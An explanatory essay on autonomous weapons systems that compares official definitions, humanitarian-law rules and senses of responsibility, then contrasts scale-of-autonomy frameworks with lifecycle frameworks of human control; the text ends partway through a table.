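# Autonomy in weapons systems as a spectrum or across the lifecycle, and where human responsibility lies

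## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to be responsible for them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use such weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The typical targets are radars, warships and incoming missiles. Armed forces mostly use the weapons where no civilians are present, and an operator who can intervene is nearly always watching. The ICRC also sees growing military interest in using them against a wider range of targets.

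States have argued for more than a decade over whether autonomous weapons need their own rules, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms with excessively harmful or indiscriminate effects. At a review conference in November 2026, the parties gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The experts are to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

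Many writers place a weapon's autonomy on a scale from full human control to full machine independence, and judge its position at the moment of use. Others look for human control in decisions made over the weapon's whole life, from design, testing and purchase to command and operation. A stricter position is that a person must exercise judgement over each attack. A writer can combine the first two approaches, using the scale to describe the machine and the life cycle to identify the people who answer for it. All of these positions depend on what counts as an autonomous weapon and on what it means to be responsible for one.

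### Critical functions

The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as systems that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Selecting a target and applying force to it are the weapon's critical functions. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radar signals, and its software compares the readings with a target profile, a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

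The US Department of Defense uses a similar definition in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), its directive on developing and using these weapons. The definition covers any weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the department dropped "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. The word "can" matters more, because it means the definition includes a weapon able to select and engage targets by itself even if an operator is watching and can override it.

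Whether a weapon moves autonomously is separate from whether it is an autonomous weapon. A drone might take off, follow a route and land without a pilot at the controls, while a crew on the ground studies the video, picks the target and fires. That drone is not an autonomous weapon under either definition, because people perform both critical functions. A close-in weapon system, a warship's last defence against incoming missiles, does qualify. The gun goes only where the crew steers the ship, but in its automatic mode it detects a missile, tracks it and opens fire without a command from anyone. A casual observer would probably still call the drone the more autonomous of the two.

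The boundary is finer for homing missiles. The US Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A crew that sends a missile at a formation it has found has therefore selected the target, while a missile launched to look for any tank of a given model selects its own. The department also counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on what crews do, not only on what the missile can do.

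### How official definitions differ

Governments have not agreed on which weapons count as autonomous. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions that states and international organisations put forward between 2012 and 2020. Read literally, seven of them conflict even on whether the ship's gun qualifies.

| Source of the definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | A close-in gun with a human supervisor |
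|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2016 | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Inside |
| United States, 2012 | It can select and engage targets after activation, with or without a supervisor | Inside |
| Norway, 2017 | It searches for, identifies and attacks targets with no operator intervening; highly automatic weapons within tight limits of space and time do not count | Probably outside |
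| Netherlands, 2017 | It selects and engages targets that match set criteria, and no human can stop the attack after launch | Outside |
| France, 2016 | It has no link of any kind to the military chain of command | Outside |
| China, 2018 | It is lethal, runs without human control throughout, has no means of termination, strikes indiscriminately and learns | Outside |
| United Kingdom, 2018 | It understands "higher-level intent and direction" | Outside |

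The choice of definition has political consequences, because a government with a narrow one can support a ban and give up nothing. Taddeo and Blanchard make this complaint about the British definition, which describes abilities that no AI system had when they wrote. They cite the campaign group Article 36, which warned that a British promise not to develop such weapons could sound progressive while constraining nothing. China's support for a ban has the same weakness. Narrow definitions do allow lawmakers to act before a technology arrives, as Taddeo and Blanchard acknowledge. They still reject the approach because it draws attention away from weapons that armed forces already have. A broad definition has the advantage of including existing weapons, so people can ask what makes some of them acceptable.

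Their second criticism is that several governments conflate autonomy with control. France, for instance, counts a weapon as autonomous only if no human supervises it. On Taddeo and Blanchard's account, autonomy concerns whether a machine can operate without another agent's intervention, while control concerns whether people supervise it, restrict it or decline to deploy it. The ship's gun, for example, fires autonomously under human supervision. Showing that a weapon is highly autonomous therefore does not by itself show that nobody controls it.

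Taddeo and Blanchard consider the ICRC and United States definitions the most comprehensive, but note that both leave out learning, which only France and China mention. A weapon that keeps learning in the field becomes somewhat different from the one that testers approved. Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition allows for this. They define an autonomous weapon as one that can at least change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal without another agent's direct intervention, and that may also be able to change the rules by which it moves from one state to the next. Their wording is loose in one respect. It covers a system that can "identify, select or attack" a target alone, and the "or" could include a weapon that only identifies targets and leaves the rest to a person. The word "select" is also unclear in the American definition. Heather Roff, a scholar they cite, objected that this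 definition does not settle whether selecting a target includes detecting it.

Landmines are the hardest weapons to classify. Taddeo and Blanchard exclude them because a mine reacts to a footstep without pursuing a goal. The ICRC includes them as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets off the explosion without anyone else intervening. The US directive does not apply to mines. Taddeo and Blanchard disagree with the ICRC less than it seems, because they ask what kind of machine a mine is, while the ICRC asks what the person who lays it knows and chooses. The ICRC's test is more useful for questions of responsibility, because whoever lays a mine does not choose who will step on it, and newer weapons are troubling for the same reason.

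### Three rules of humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules, each set out by the ICRC, matter most here.

Distinction means that attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. They also may not attack fighters who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless. A person's status can change within seconds, unlike that of a warship, which remains a military objective from one hour to the next.

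The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attackers expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They have to weigh the two before the attack, in its particular circumstances.

Precautions in attack are practical steps to protect civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as they can. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

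All three rules are hard to apply without knowing what the weapon will strike. The ICRC holds that the user must judge in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, which is possible only under tight limits on targets, place and duration. Not everyone reads the law this way. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) describes two readings. On the first, armed forces may combine people and machines as they like so long as the effects are lawful. On the second, the law also requires human beings to make certain judgements themselves. A very accurate weapon would largely satisfy the first reading, but it would satisfy the second only if a person had also made those judgements.

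### Six senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "autonomous", and people on all sides of the debate switch between its senses. An example helps to keep them apart. A commander launches a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, to destroy utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. The munition strikes a similarly shaped truck full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC gives this confusion between trucks as an example of high risk.

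In the weakest sense, people are responsible for whatever they helped to cause, whether or not they were at fault. The engineer who wrote the truck profile contributed to these deaths, and so did the driver who brought the munition to the launch site. The munition is also responsible in this sense, as a storm is responsible for a flood.

A duty attached to a role is different because it exists before anything goes wrong. If an intelligence officer's job is to report what traffic uses the road, she is responsible for doing so even on days when no one launches a weapon.

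A person deserves moral blame only if they were at fault. A commander who launched a weapon despite having read that refugees were on the road deserves blame for their deaths. A commander who checked carefully but received false information from a trusted colleague probably does not, although he caused the same deaths.

Criminal liability is narrower still, because a court must find both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. For international crimes, *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Boutin, 2021) describes that state of mind as intent or awareness of the consequences. A programmer who deliberately wrote the target profile to match civilian trucks could be liable, but an operator who launched the munition with little understanding of what it would do might not be.

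State responsibility falls on a country, not a person. The law attributes the conduct of soldiers and officials to their state, which is responsible for a breach even if it causes no damage. If the defence ministry of a state party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, bought the munition without the legal check the treaty requires, the state would be in breach before anyone launched the munition.

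Finally, the army has a duty to explain to the families, and to any inquiry, how the munition came to strike that truck, even if nobody turns out to be at fault. It cannot do this without usable records, so Boulanin and colleagues treat the ability to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to particular people as a condition of lawful use.

Several of these senses of responsibility can apply to the same strike, or only some of them. Boutin stresses that the legal forms are complementary, so a soldier's criminal liability does not displace the state's responsibility. But a state can be responsible where no soldier has committed a crime, and a person can deserve blame that no court has the power to impose. Some claims about responsibility only appear to contradict each other because they use the word in different senses. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to answer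 although no one meets the conditions for being held responsible. Critics who speak of such gaps usually have moral blame or criminal guilt in mind, so the reply that the state will always be liable, even if correct, does not address their concern.

### Whose act is the attack?

A soldier who aims and fires a rifle chooses the target and applies the force in one act. With an autonomous weapon, these steps are separate, and several people share the human decisions. In the case of the truck, an engineer wrote the profile, officials approved the purchase, a commander chose the area and the hours, and an operator activated the munition, but none of them picked that particular truck.

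The ICRC argues that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because the law requires human assessments, and these can only come before activation if nobody intervenes afterwards. It acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins, and that one alternative is the moment when a particular object triggers the weapon. Israel's delegate made a similar point to the ICRC's in 2018, telling other governments that humans always make the decisions. But the person who launches a weapon may know little about what will follow, so the launch alone may not settle who is responsible. Boutin suggests that where machines act too fast for an operator to judge, the critical human decisions may come earlier, in design, testing, acquisition and deployment. Those who want human control over each attack would reply that no earlier decision can replace a judgement about the particular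 target at the time of the attack. These positions differ on which human decision makes an attack someone's act when the weapon chooses its own target.

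## Autonomy as a position on a scale

The spectrum view treats a weapon's autonomy as a position on a single scale. It comes from engineering, where the practical question was how much of a task to hand over to a computer.

### From underwater robots to weapons

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and robot arms remotely. A fully autonomous robot was not yet technically possible (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*), so the report described intermediate ways to divide a decision between an operator and a computer. Its table of these divisions ran to three pages, but later writers usually reproduce a condensed list of ten levels.

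At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the computer acts without waiting for approval or a veto. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

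The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the operator has fallen asleep or lost the radio link, the action does not happen at level 5, because the computer waits for approval, but it goes ahead at level 6.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, divides robotic weapons into three categories. A human is in the loop if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human is on the loop if the weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human is out of the loop if the weapon does both with no human input. The report also treats a weapon with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" if the supervision is so limited that it makes no real difference. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched these categories to the classes of weapon in the US directive.

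Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, found the phrase "in the loop" too vague. In an article for ICIP, a Catalan peace institute, he wrote that it could mean pressing a button to start an attack, or even programming a weapon for a mission. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) offered governments five levels of control instead. The three taxonomies correspond roughly as follows.

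| Division of work | Sheridan and Verplank | Human Rights Watch | Sharkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human finds the target, decides and acts | 1 | In the loop | 1 |
| The machine lists options and the human chooses | 2–3 | In the loop | 2 |
| The machine proposes one option and needs approval | 4–5 | In the loop | 3 |
| The machine acts unless the human vetoes in time | 6 | On the loop | 4 |
| The machine acts without a human decision | 7–10 | Out of the loop | 5 |

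Sharkey merges the top four engineering levels, which differ only in what the human learns after the event. That difference comes too late to matter to the person under attack, but it matters to an army that has to explain a strike to the victims' families, because a weapon that reports nothing leaves no evidence.

His ranking rests on a distinction from psychology between automatic and deliberative reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast, but it suppresses doubt, invents causes and ignores missing evidence. An observer who relies on it may mistake muckrakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or a man shooting at a wolf among his goats for an enemy. Deliberation can correct these mistakes, but it takes time and attention, and stress easily disrupts it.

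Sharkey therefore asks whether each level leaves room for deliberation. Level 1 is his ideal. Level 2 could be acceptable if the operator has enough time, although people may be tempted to take whatever is at the top of a ranked list. Level 3 keeps a human in the loop to approve every attack, but Sharkey rejects it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Level 4 adds time pressure, and letting an attack proceed by default also undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. Level 5 gives both critical functions to the machine.

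### What the scale is good for

The best argument for the scale is that it tracks how much chance a human has to stop a strike. In the earlier example, a loitering munition mistakes a truck full of fleeing civilians for one that enemy soldiers have taken over. At Sharkey's level 3, the munition sends a picture of the truck and waits for approval, so an operator who notices children on board can refuse. At level 4, she has to notice them before her time to veto the strike runs out. At level 5, nobody sees the picture before the strike. Better software might make this mistake rarer, but at level 5 there would still be nobody in a position to correct it.

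The scale also gives engineers and diplomats a common vocabulary. "Human control" can mean almost anything in a government statement, but a veto with a time limit is specific enough for an engineer to build and a diplomat to object to. Designers have also found the intermediate levels useful, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents them as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what is happening. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) proposes a way to compare systems' autonomy by watching them run, which could help armed forces identify an opponent's autonomous systems. This would also be valuable to treaty inspectors, although behaviour alone might not reveal whether an operator had a veto and chose not to use it.

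Finally, lawmakers can set a threshold on the scale. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons with the human out of the loop, including those with only nominal supervision. Sharkey's threshold is stricter and falls between his levels 2 and 3. Both refer to the same divisions of work, so it is clear that they disagree about whether a person who approves a machine's single suggestion exercises enough judgement.

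A threshold need not be the same for every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for Sharkey's committee, propose if-then rules. The "if" part describes the use, including where a weapon will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part states which of five levels of control the law requires. They adapt Sharkey's list but reword level 4 to say that the human keeps the power to override the weapon and abort the attack, without mentioning restricted time. This small change in wording matters because a supervisor with ten minutes to intervene is in a very different position from one with ten seconds.

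### Who answers at each level

*Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016) recast autonomy as supervisory control, partly to make the allocation of responsibility clearer. A list of levels does not provide a theory of responsibility, but it suggests looking first at the last human who could have stopped the strike.

At levels 1 to 3 of Sharkey's list, the last human involved is the operator who chose or approved the target. If she saw that children were there and approved the strike anyway, she deserves blame and might face trial. At level 4, the last human is the operator who let the time for a veto run out. Her fault, if any, is failing to veto the strike, and it depends on whether she had a real chance to do so. Long before the debate about weapons, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the general problem that automation was creating jobs with "very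 high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

As the level of autonomy rises, it becomes less clear who should be held responsible for a strike. At level 5 nobody can intervene at the moment of the strike, so responsibility has to be sought among people further removed from it. Human Rights Watch considers the commander who deployed the weapon, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot itself. It concludes that holding any of the first three liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that nobody could punish the robot.

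This claim concerns individual blame and criminal liability; a state answers for its soldiers' conduct at every level of the scale. Even among individuals, the last person able to intervene may not have had the most influence on the outcome. An operator with eight seconds to veto may have contributed much less to the deaths than the engineer who wrote the truck profile or the commander who chose a road that refugees were using.

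Sharkey responds by requiring more of the operator or commander, who should know the target area, take an active part in the attack, have time to deliberate, and be able to react to changes and call off the attack. Someone who meets all these conditions can reasonably be held responsible. But when nobody meets them, the scale gives a reason to forbid the weapon and helps little in deciding who should answer for a strike that has already happened.

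### One weapon, several functions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later expanded the single list by distinguishing types of automation as well as levels. The types are acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying out an action, and each can have its own level. A single number would therefore be misleading for a drone system that collected and sorted video by itself, left the choice of target entirely to a person, and then guided the missile without help.

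Weapons can also be classified by which of their functions are autonomous. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) lists four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger autonomously, and some also navigate, but people choose their targets. In the paper's description, the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun targets autonomously, using motion detectors, but its trigger, navigation and mobility are not autonomous. A count of autonomous functions would rank the guided munition higher, although the sentry gun automates targeting, the function that worries people most.

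A defender of the scale can reply that it should measure only who selects the target and who applies force, because these critical functions are what matter in law. The guided munition then ranks low because a person chose its target, and the sentry gun sits at about Sharkey's level 3 because the machine selects a target and a person fires. This is a good reply, and it explains why the ICRC and the US Department of Defense both define autonomous weapons by selection and engagement.

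However, the critical functions depend on the others. Johnson and colleagues ask whether presenting options is a lower level of autonomy than choosing among them if the machine filters the options and the person has no other way to know what they are. Suppose software lists four trucks as possible targets, but it has wrongly included a civilian truck and left out the video that would reveal the error. The operator chooses the target, which is Sharkey's level 2, but the software has already done much of the selecting. Sharkey also requires the operator to have full awareness of the target area, which this operator lacks. That extra condition rules out the arrangement, but level 2 by itself would allow it.

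### The advice to drop levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, went further than dividing the scale. In presenting the findings of *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), it told the department to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". The board's task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels and called them "counter-productive" because they directed attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. In the task force's view, the studies also wrongly implied that machines have discrete levels of intelligence and that designers can build a class of vehicles to operate at one level for a whole mission.

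Under the three-part replacement framework, designers would decide which cognitive tasks belong to the computer and which to people at each echelon, such as the operator of one vehicle or a commander above them. They would plan how that division changes during the mission. They would also state the trade-offs openly, so that a gain in one respect did not hide a drawback in another.

Much of this criticism addresses a different question from the one diplomats ask. The task force thought the Pentagon was using too little autonomy, and it wanted better designs and wider adoption. A taxonomy that offers little help in designing a control system can still be useful for drafting a prohibition.

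The point about whole missions is harder to dismiss, because a weapon's level of autonomy can change during a mission. A drone may be under close human control until its radio link fails. It may then circle or fly home as programmed, but designers could in principle program another weapon to continue its attack. A rule that refers to a weapon's level must therefore specify the time at which that level is assessed. The natural choice is the moment the weapon applies force, with the rule also covering what happens if communications fail.

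The task force's report prompted *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), which attacks the whole idea. Its myths include the beliefs that autonomy has only one dimension and that it comes in clearly separated levels. Johnson and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, had given the reasons two years earlier. They distinguished self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, from self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient because it can clean a room unaided. A missile that guides itself perfectly to the tank its crew selected is also self-sufficient, but it has very little freedom over what to attack. Calling that missile "semi-autonomous" doesn't make clear how self-sufficient or how self-directed it is.

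They also argue that autonomy is always relative to a task. Cars in a robot race might be fully autonomous at finding their way around the course but unable to fetch groceries. A car that can follow a road but not cope with traffic is semi-autonomous in the race, and becomes fully autonomous if the organisers redefine the task as driving on an empty road. Nearly any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The original title of Sheridan and Verplank's table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied it to entire systems. Sheridan said afterwards that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

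The limit in the title lets the scale's defenders reply that the decisive step is the decision to use force against a particular target, and rank that step alone. This makes the scale much more precise, but it brings back the dispute over when an attack begins. A loitering munition ranks at the bottom of the scale if the step is its launch, which a human carries out, and at the top if the step is the choice of the truck it hits, which the machine makes. Both descriptions are true of the same munition on the same flight, so people who disagree about its level may be disagreeing about which human act the law should examine.

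People still use the scale despite the criticism. Much more recently than the task force's report, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* revived levels for software agents, treating autonomy as a design decision that can be considered separately from capability. Kim, Anthis and Sebo, in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that researchers still rarely discuss robot autonomy beyond one dimension. The scale probably persists partly because three loop categories are easier to explain in a speech than a framework of echelons and trade-offs.

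### Three weapons at the top of the scale

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American defence scholars, separate three things that are often conflated under the word "autonomy": the relationship between the human and the machine, the complexity of the machine, and the function it automates. The loop categories describe only the relationship, so a higher category does not imply a more complex machine. A landmine is very simple, but no human is in or on the loop once someone has laid it, while a sophisticated targeting system may need human permission before every shot. A rule aimed at advanced artificial intelligence would therefore not cover landmines.

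The defenders can accept this, since they want to know what the human can do. But the relationship alone is also a poor guide to how dangerous a weapon is. The mine, the Harpy and a point-defence gun, such as a warship's close-in weapon system, illustrate this. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that a crew launches from a vehicle behind the battle zone. It flies over an area searching for radar signals and dives onto a transmitter that matches its target profile.

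| Weapon | Place on the scale | What triggers it | Where and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Out of the loop; level 5 | The pressure of a foot or vehicle, whoever it belongs to | One spot, possibly for years |
| Harpy | Out of the loop; level 5 | A radar signal that matches its profile | A wide area, for hours |
| Point-defence gun | On the loop; level 4, or in effect level 5 if the crew has no time to react | A fast object approaching the ship | Around the ship, while the crew leaves automatic mode on |

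The mine and the Harpy have the same rank but endanger people in very different ways. A child can set off a mine years after the war has ended. The Harpy homes on a radar signal, so a child walking past would not attract it, but one could die if the radar is beside a house, because the weapon does not assess the surroundings. A few seconds can change the gun's rank. The crew may have time to stop it when the target is slow, but supervision may be nominal when the target is fast, which would put the gun beside the mine on a strict reading of the test in *Losing Humanity*. Yet at sea, far from civilian traffic, the gun is probably the least dangerous of the three to civilians.

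In 2012, however, Human Rights Watch listed automatic defences against incoming munitions as precursors to fully autonomous weapons, which in its view did not yet exist. This is hard to reconcile with a test based only on how limited the supervision is. Its judgement may also have depended on the kind of target, as critics of the scale would expect.

Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, explains the difference better by identifying three ways in which people govern a weapon. Direction means specifying what it will do, from its first programming to the orders on the battlefield. Monitoring means observing it, and control means being able to change what it is doing in real time. The loop categories cover monitoring and control but not direction, although strong direction can make up for weakness in the other two. If people have fixed the target, timing and method of attack and the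 weapon cannot alter them, Scherer considers it no more autonomous than the fire-and-forget missiles that armies have had for decades.

On his account, the Harpy's crew exercises some direction by restricting the weapon to certain radars, and the gun's crew does so by restricting it to fast approaching objects. The person who lays a mine decides where it goes but almost nothing about whom it will kill. Such restrictions are a form of ex ante control, which people exercise before activation by limiting targets, area, duration and conditions of use. Defenders of the scale can fairly reply that direction cannot respond to surprises. If a bus stops beside the radar after launch, a carefully written target profile will not save the passengers, but someone watching with a working abort switch might. How far ex ante control can replace a human's chance to intervene depends on how likely such surprises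 are, and they are far more likely in a town than on the open sea.

This is why Amoroso and Tamburrini's conditional rules are useful. They could permit level 4 for a gun defending a ship at sea but require level 1 or 2 for a munition over a town. The scale would still define the human's role at each level, and the place and the target would determine which role the law requires.

### Thirteen dimensions in place of one

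The most elaborate alternative comes from CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) looked for everything that people should consider before transferring a decision to a machine. Their team drew 4,641 "risk elements" from almost 200 documents, including military doctrine, national AI strategies, papers on self-driving cars and publications by groups that want autonomous weapons banned. They removed duplicates and any elements that were untestable or not specific to autonomy, then phrased the remaining 565 as questions and sorted them into 13 dimensions. They sent the results to specialists in the Department of Defense for comment.

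The dimensions are shared terminology, continuity of legal accountability, degree of autonomy, necessity of autonomy, command and control, the presence of protected people and objects, audit logs from before operations, audit logs from during operations, human-machine teaming, the adequacy of testing, training, the duration and geographic extent of the mission, and civil and natural rights. Buyers can turn the questions into contract requirements, and commanders can use them as a checklist before a mission. One question is whether the system can report a malfunction to its operator. If enemy jamming might prevent that, the commander must reduce the risk or accept it.

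Stumborg and colleagues keep the old scale as their third dimension. It runs from zero autonomy, where a human performs every function, to full autonomy, where the machine does. They prefer "degree" to "level" because levels imply rigid bands, and they think that trying to define those bands holds up progress. For this dimension, they ask whether people can adjust the degree of autonomy as their tolerance for risk changes. They still treat autonomy as something a system can have more or less of, and the disagreement is about how much a system's degree of autonomy can tell us.

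A profile of this kind easily separates the three weapons. The mine does badly on duration, on protected people and on command and control, since nobody can recall it. The gun does well on most counts as long as friendly aircraft stay away. The profile does not give an overall ranking, however. One weapon is clearly preferable to another only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one, and real weapons will often fail that test. The Harpy, for example, does better than the mine on duration but worse on geographic extent, because it covers a wider area. To rank the weapons, someone must decide how much each dimension counts, and governments would then argue about the weights.

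Stumborg and colleagues left the 565 elements unranked because importance depends on the operation. They also warn against judging a concern's importance by how often it appears in the literature. The ability to recognise surrender, for example, matters greatly in many situations, yet it came up in only two of the documents they reviewed. Leaving the elements unranked makes sense for a checklist, but it also means that no combination of answers forbids a weapon, since a commander who identifies a risk can still accept it. A state seeking a treaty would regard that as a serious defect.

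The profile therefore treats the scale as one thing to check rather than as a measure of the whole weapon. Some of the other dimensions, such as training and shared terminology, concern what people must do to use a machine responsibly, not how autonomous it is. This leaves anyone who wants a simple threshold without one, but a treaty could still combine a required level of human control with separate limits on targets, area and duration.

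The change matters even more for responsibility. The legal accountability dimension covers whether, at every point in an operation and for every component that might be used, a human understands how the component works and is legally accountable for authorising its use. The questions about audit logs and testing concern people who finished their work long before anyone launched the weapon. CNA's profile includes these people even when an operator is at the controls, whereas the loop scale draws attention to them only when no human can intervene.

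## Autonomy as decisions spread over a weapon's life

According to the lifecycle view, people exercise control over a weapon through decisions made throughout its life. They may therefore control a weapon that picks its own targets, provided they made the right decisions beforehand. Supporters can accept that such a weapon is highly autonomous when it strikes, but they disagree with those who consider only that moment when judging whether humans had control or who should answer for the strike.

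### Touchpoints in Geneva

In April 2018, governments met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss autonomous weapons. The chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, showed a diagram, known as the sunrise slide, of the "touchpoints" at which people and a weapon interact. It marked four phases: research and development; testing and evaluation; deployment, command and control; and use, including the power to abort. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), some delegations wanted to add an earlier phase for national policy and the decision to buy, and a later one for assessing how soldiers had used the weapon.

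By August the list had grown to six. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) numbers them from 0 to 5: political direction before development; research and development; testing, evaluation and certification; deployment, training, command and control; use and abort; and assessment after use. The same report calls autonomy "a spectrum", and gives this as one reason a purely technical threshold would be difficult to define. The delegates evidently saw no conflict between treating the machine's autonomy as a matter of degree and considering human responsibility across the weapon's entire life.

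Britain submitted a working paper called *Human Machine Touchpoints* to the August session, on human control over the development of weapons and over targeting. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's science laboratory, describes a detailed version of the sunrise diagram that the Geneva group received. The inner layer of the diagram shows the six stages, the next gives examples of activities at each stage, and the outer one adds wider influences such as regulation and standards. The diagram shows that many people can contribute to control, at different times and with very different amounts of influence.

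Some delegations did not think that spreading control in this way would reduce responsibility. The chair's summary in the United Nations report explains that accountability applies at every touchpoint, so distributing control does not dilute it. This is how accountability ought to work, but it will work that way only if someone at each touchpoint has a definite duty, and the list of phases does not assign any. The chair also noted that national rules could cover every touchpoint while international regulation might cover only some. A government could therefore endorse the whole diagram and still keep its weapon design and testing out of any treaty.

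### Australia's system of control

Australia turned the idea into a national method. At the group's March 2019 session, it presented a "system of control" that "incrementally builds upon itself" from design to use (quoted in Digital Watch, *UN GGE on LAWS*, 2019). Sanders (2024), a legal scholar who served for decades in the Australian Army, gives a fuller account in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, using a soldier's rifle as an example. Before the soldier fires, a government has decided to buy the rifle, testers have checked that it performs as expected, lawyers have confirmed that its normal use is legal, instructors have trained the soldier, and commanders have set limits on when to shoot.

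The Australian system has nine stages, which together may take decades. It begins with the strategic priorities that a government sets out in defence white papers and AI strategies. Specific legal standards apply during testing and at the weapons review, the legal check that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires before a weapon enters service. Rules of engagement and targeting directives then govern deployment, and evaluation after each action feeds back into all the other stages.

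On this approach, Sanders explains, a fully autonomous weapon with suitable design and limits on deployment could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. Proportionality makes this difficult, because the military value of a strike depends on the time, the place and the wider situation. People can address this by setting a restriction, during programming or deployment, that keeps the weapon from carrying out strikes where nobody can adequately assess those factors.

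Under a similar Dutch proposal, known as the "wider loop", commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this too permissive.

### The IEEE framework

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards, produced a more detailed framework in October 2024. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle*, a white paper on autonomous and intelligent systems in defence, aims to identify what engineers must consider to meet legal requirements and to determine who is responsible and accountable across a system's whole life.

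The IEEE group divides a weapon's life into nine stages, according to *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up. At every stage, the group looked for the people who should be responsible and accountable. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, people have the most control during political decision-making, the forming of first ideas and early research, and their work later shifts to testing and assurance, and then to training users and commanders.

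The framework also contains five activities that people repeat at each stage, including evaluating legal, ethical and policy concerns, preparing the humans who will work with the system, and assessing risks. If a team reassesses the risks at each stage and keeps every version of the assessment, an investigator can later see when somebody first noticed a danger and who let the project continue.

Assaad and Hepworth reduce the nine stages to four and apply them to a command system that recommends actions to a military commander. They want each project to establish who is accountable for every activity, and to keep records and logs and document key decisions throughout.

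| Phase | What people decide | What they put on record |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What the system may and may not do, and the commander's role in it | The laws and policies that apply, and a first forecast of risks |
| Design | Requirements, functions and interfaces for each platform | Legal requirements for each platform, conflicts between them, and a more detailed risk assessment |
| Develop | Whether the platforms, the whole system and its trained operators perform well enough | Test results that demonstrate compliance, and revised estimates of the risks |
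| Deploy | How to operate, monitor and maintain the system | Operating logs, key decisions, and comparisons of expected with actual results |

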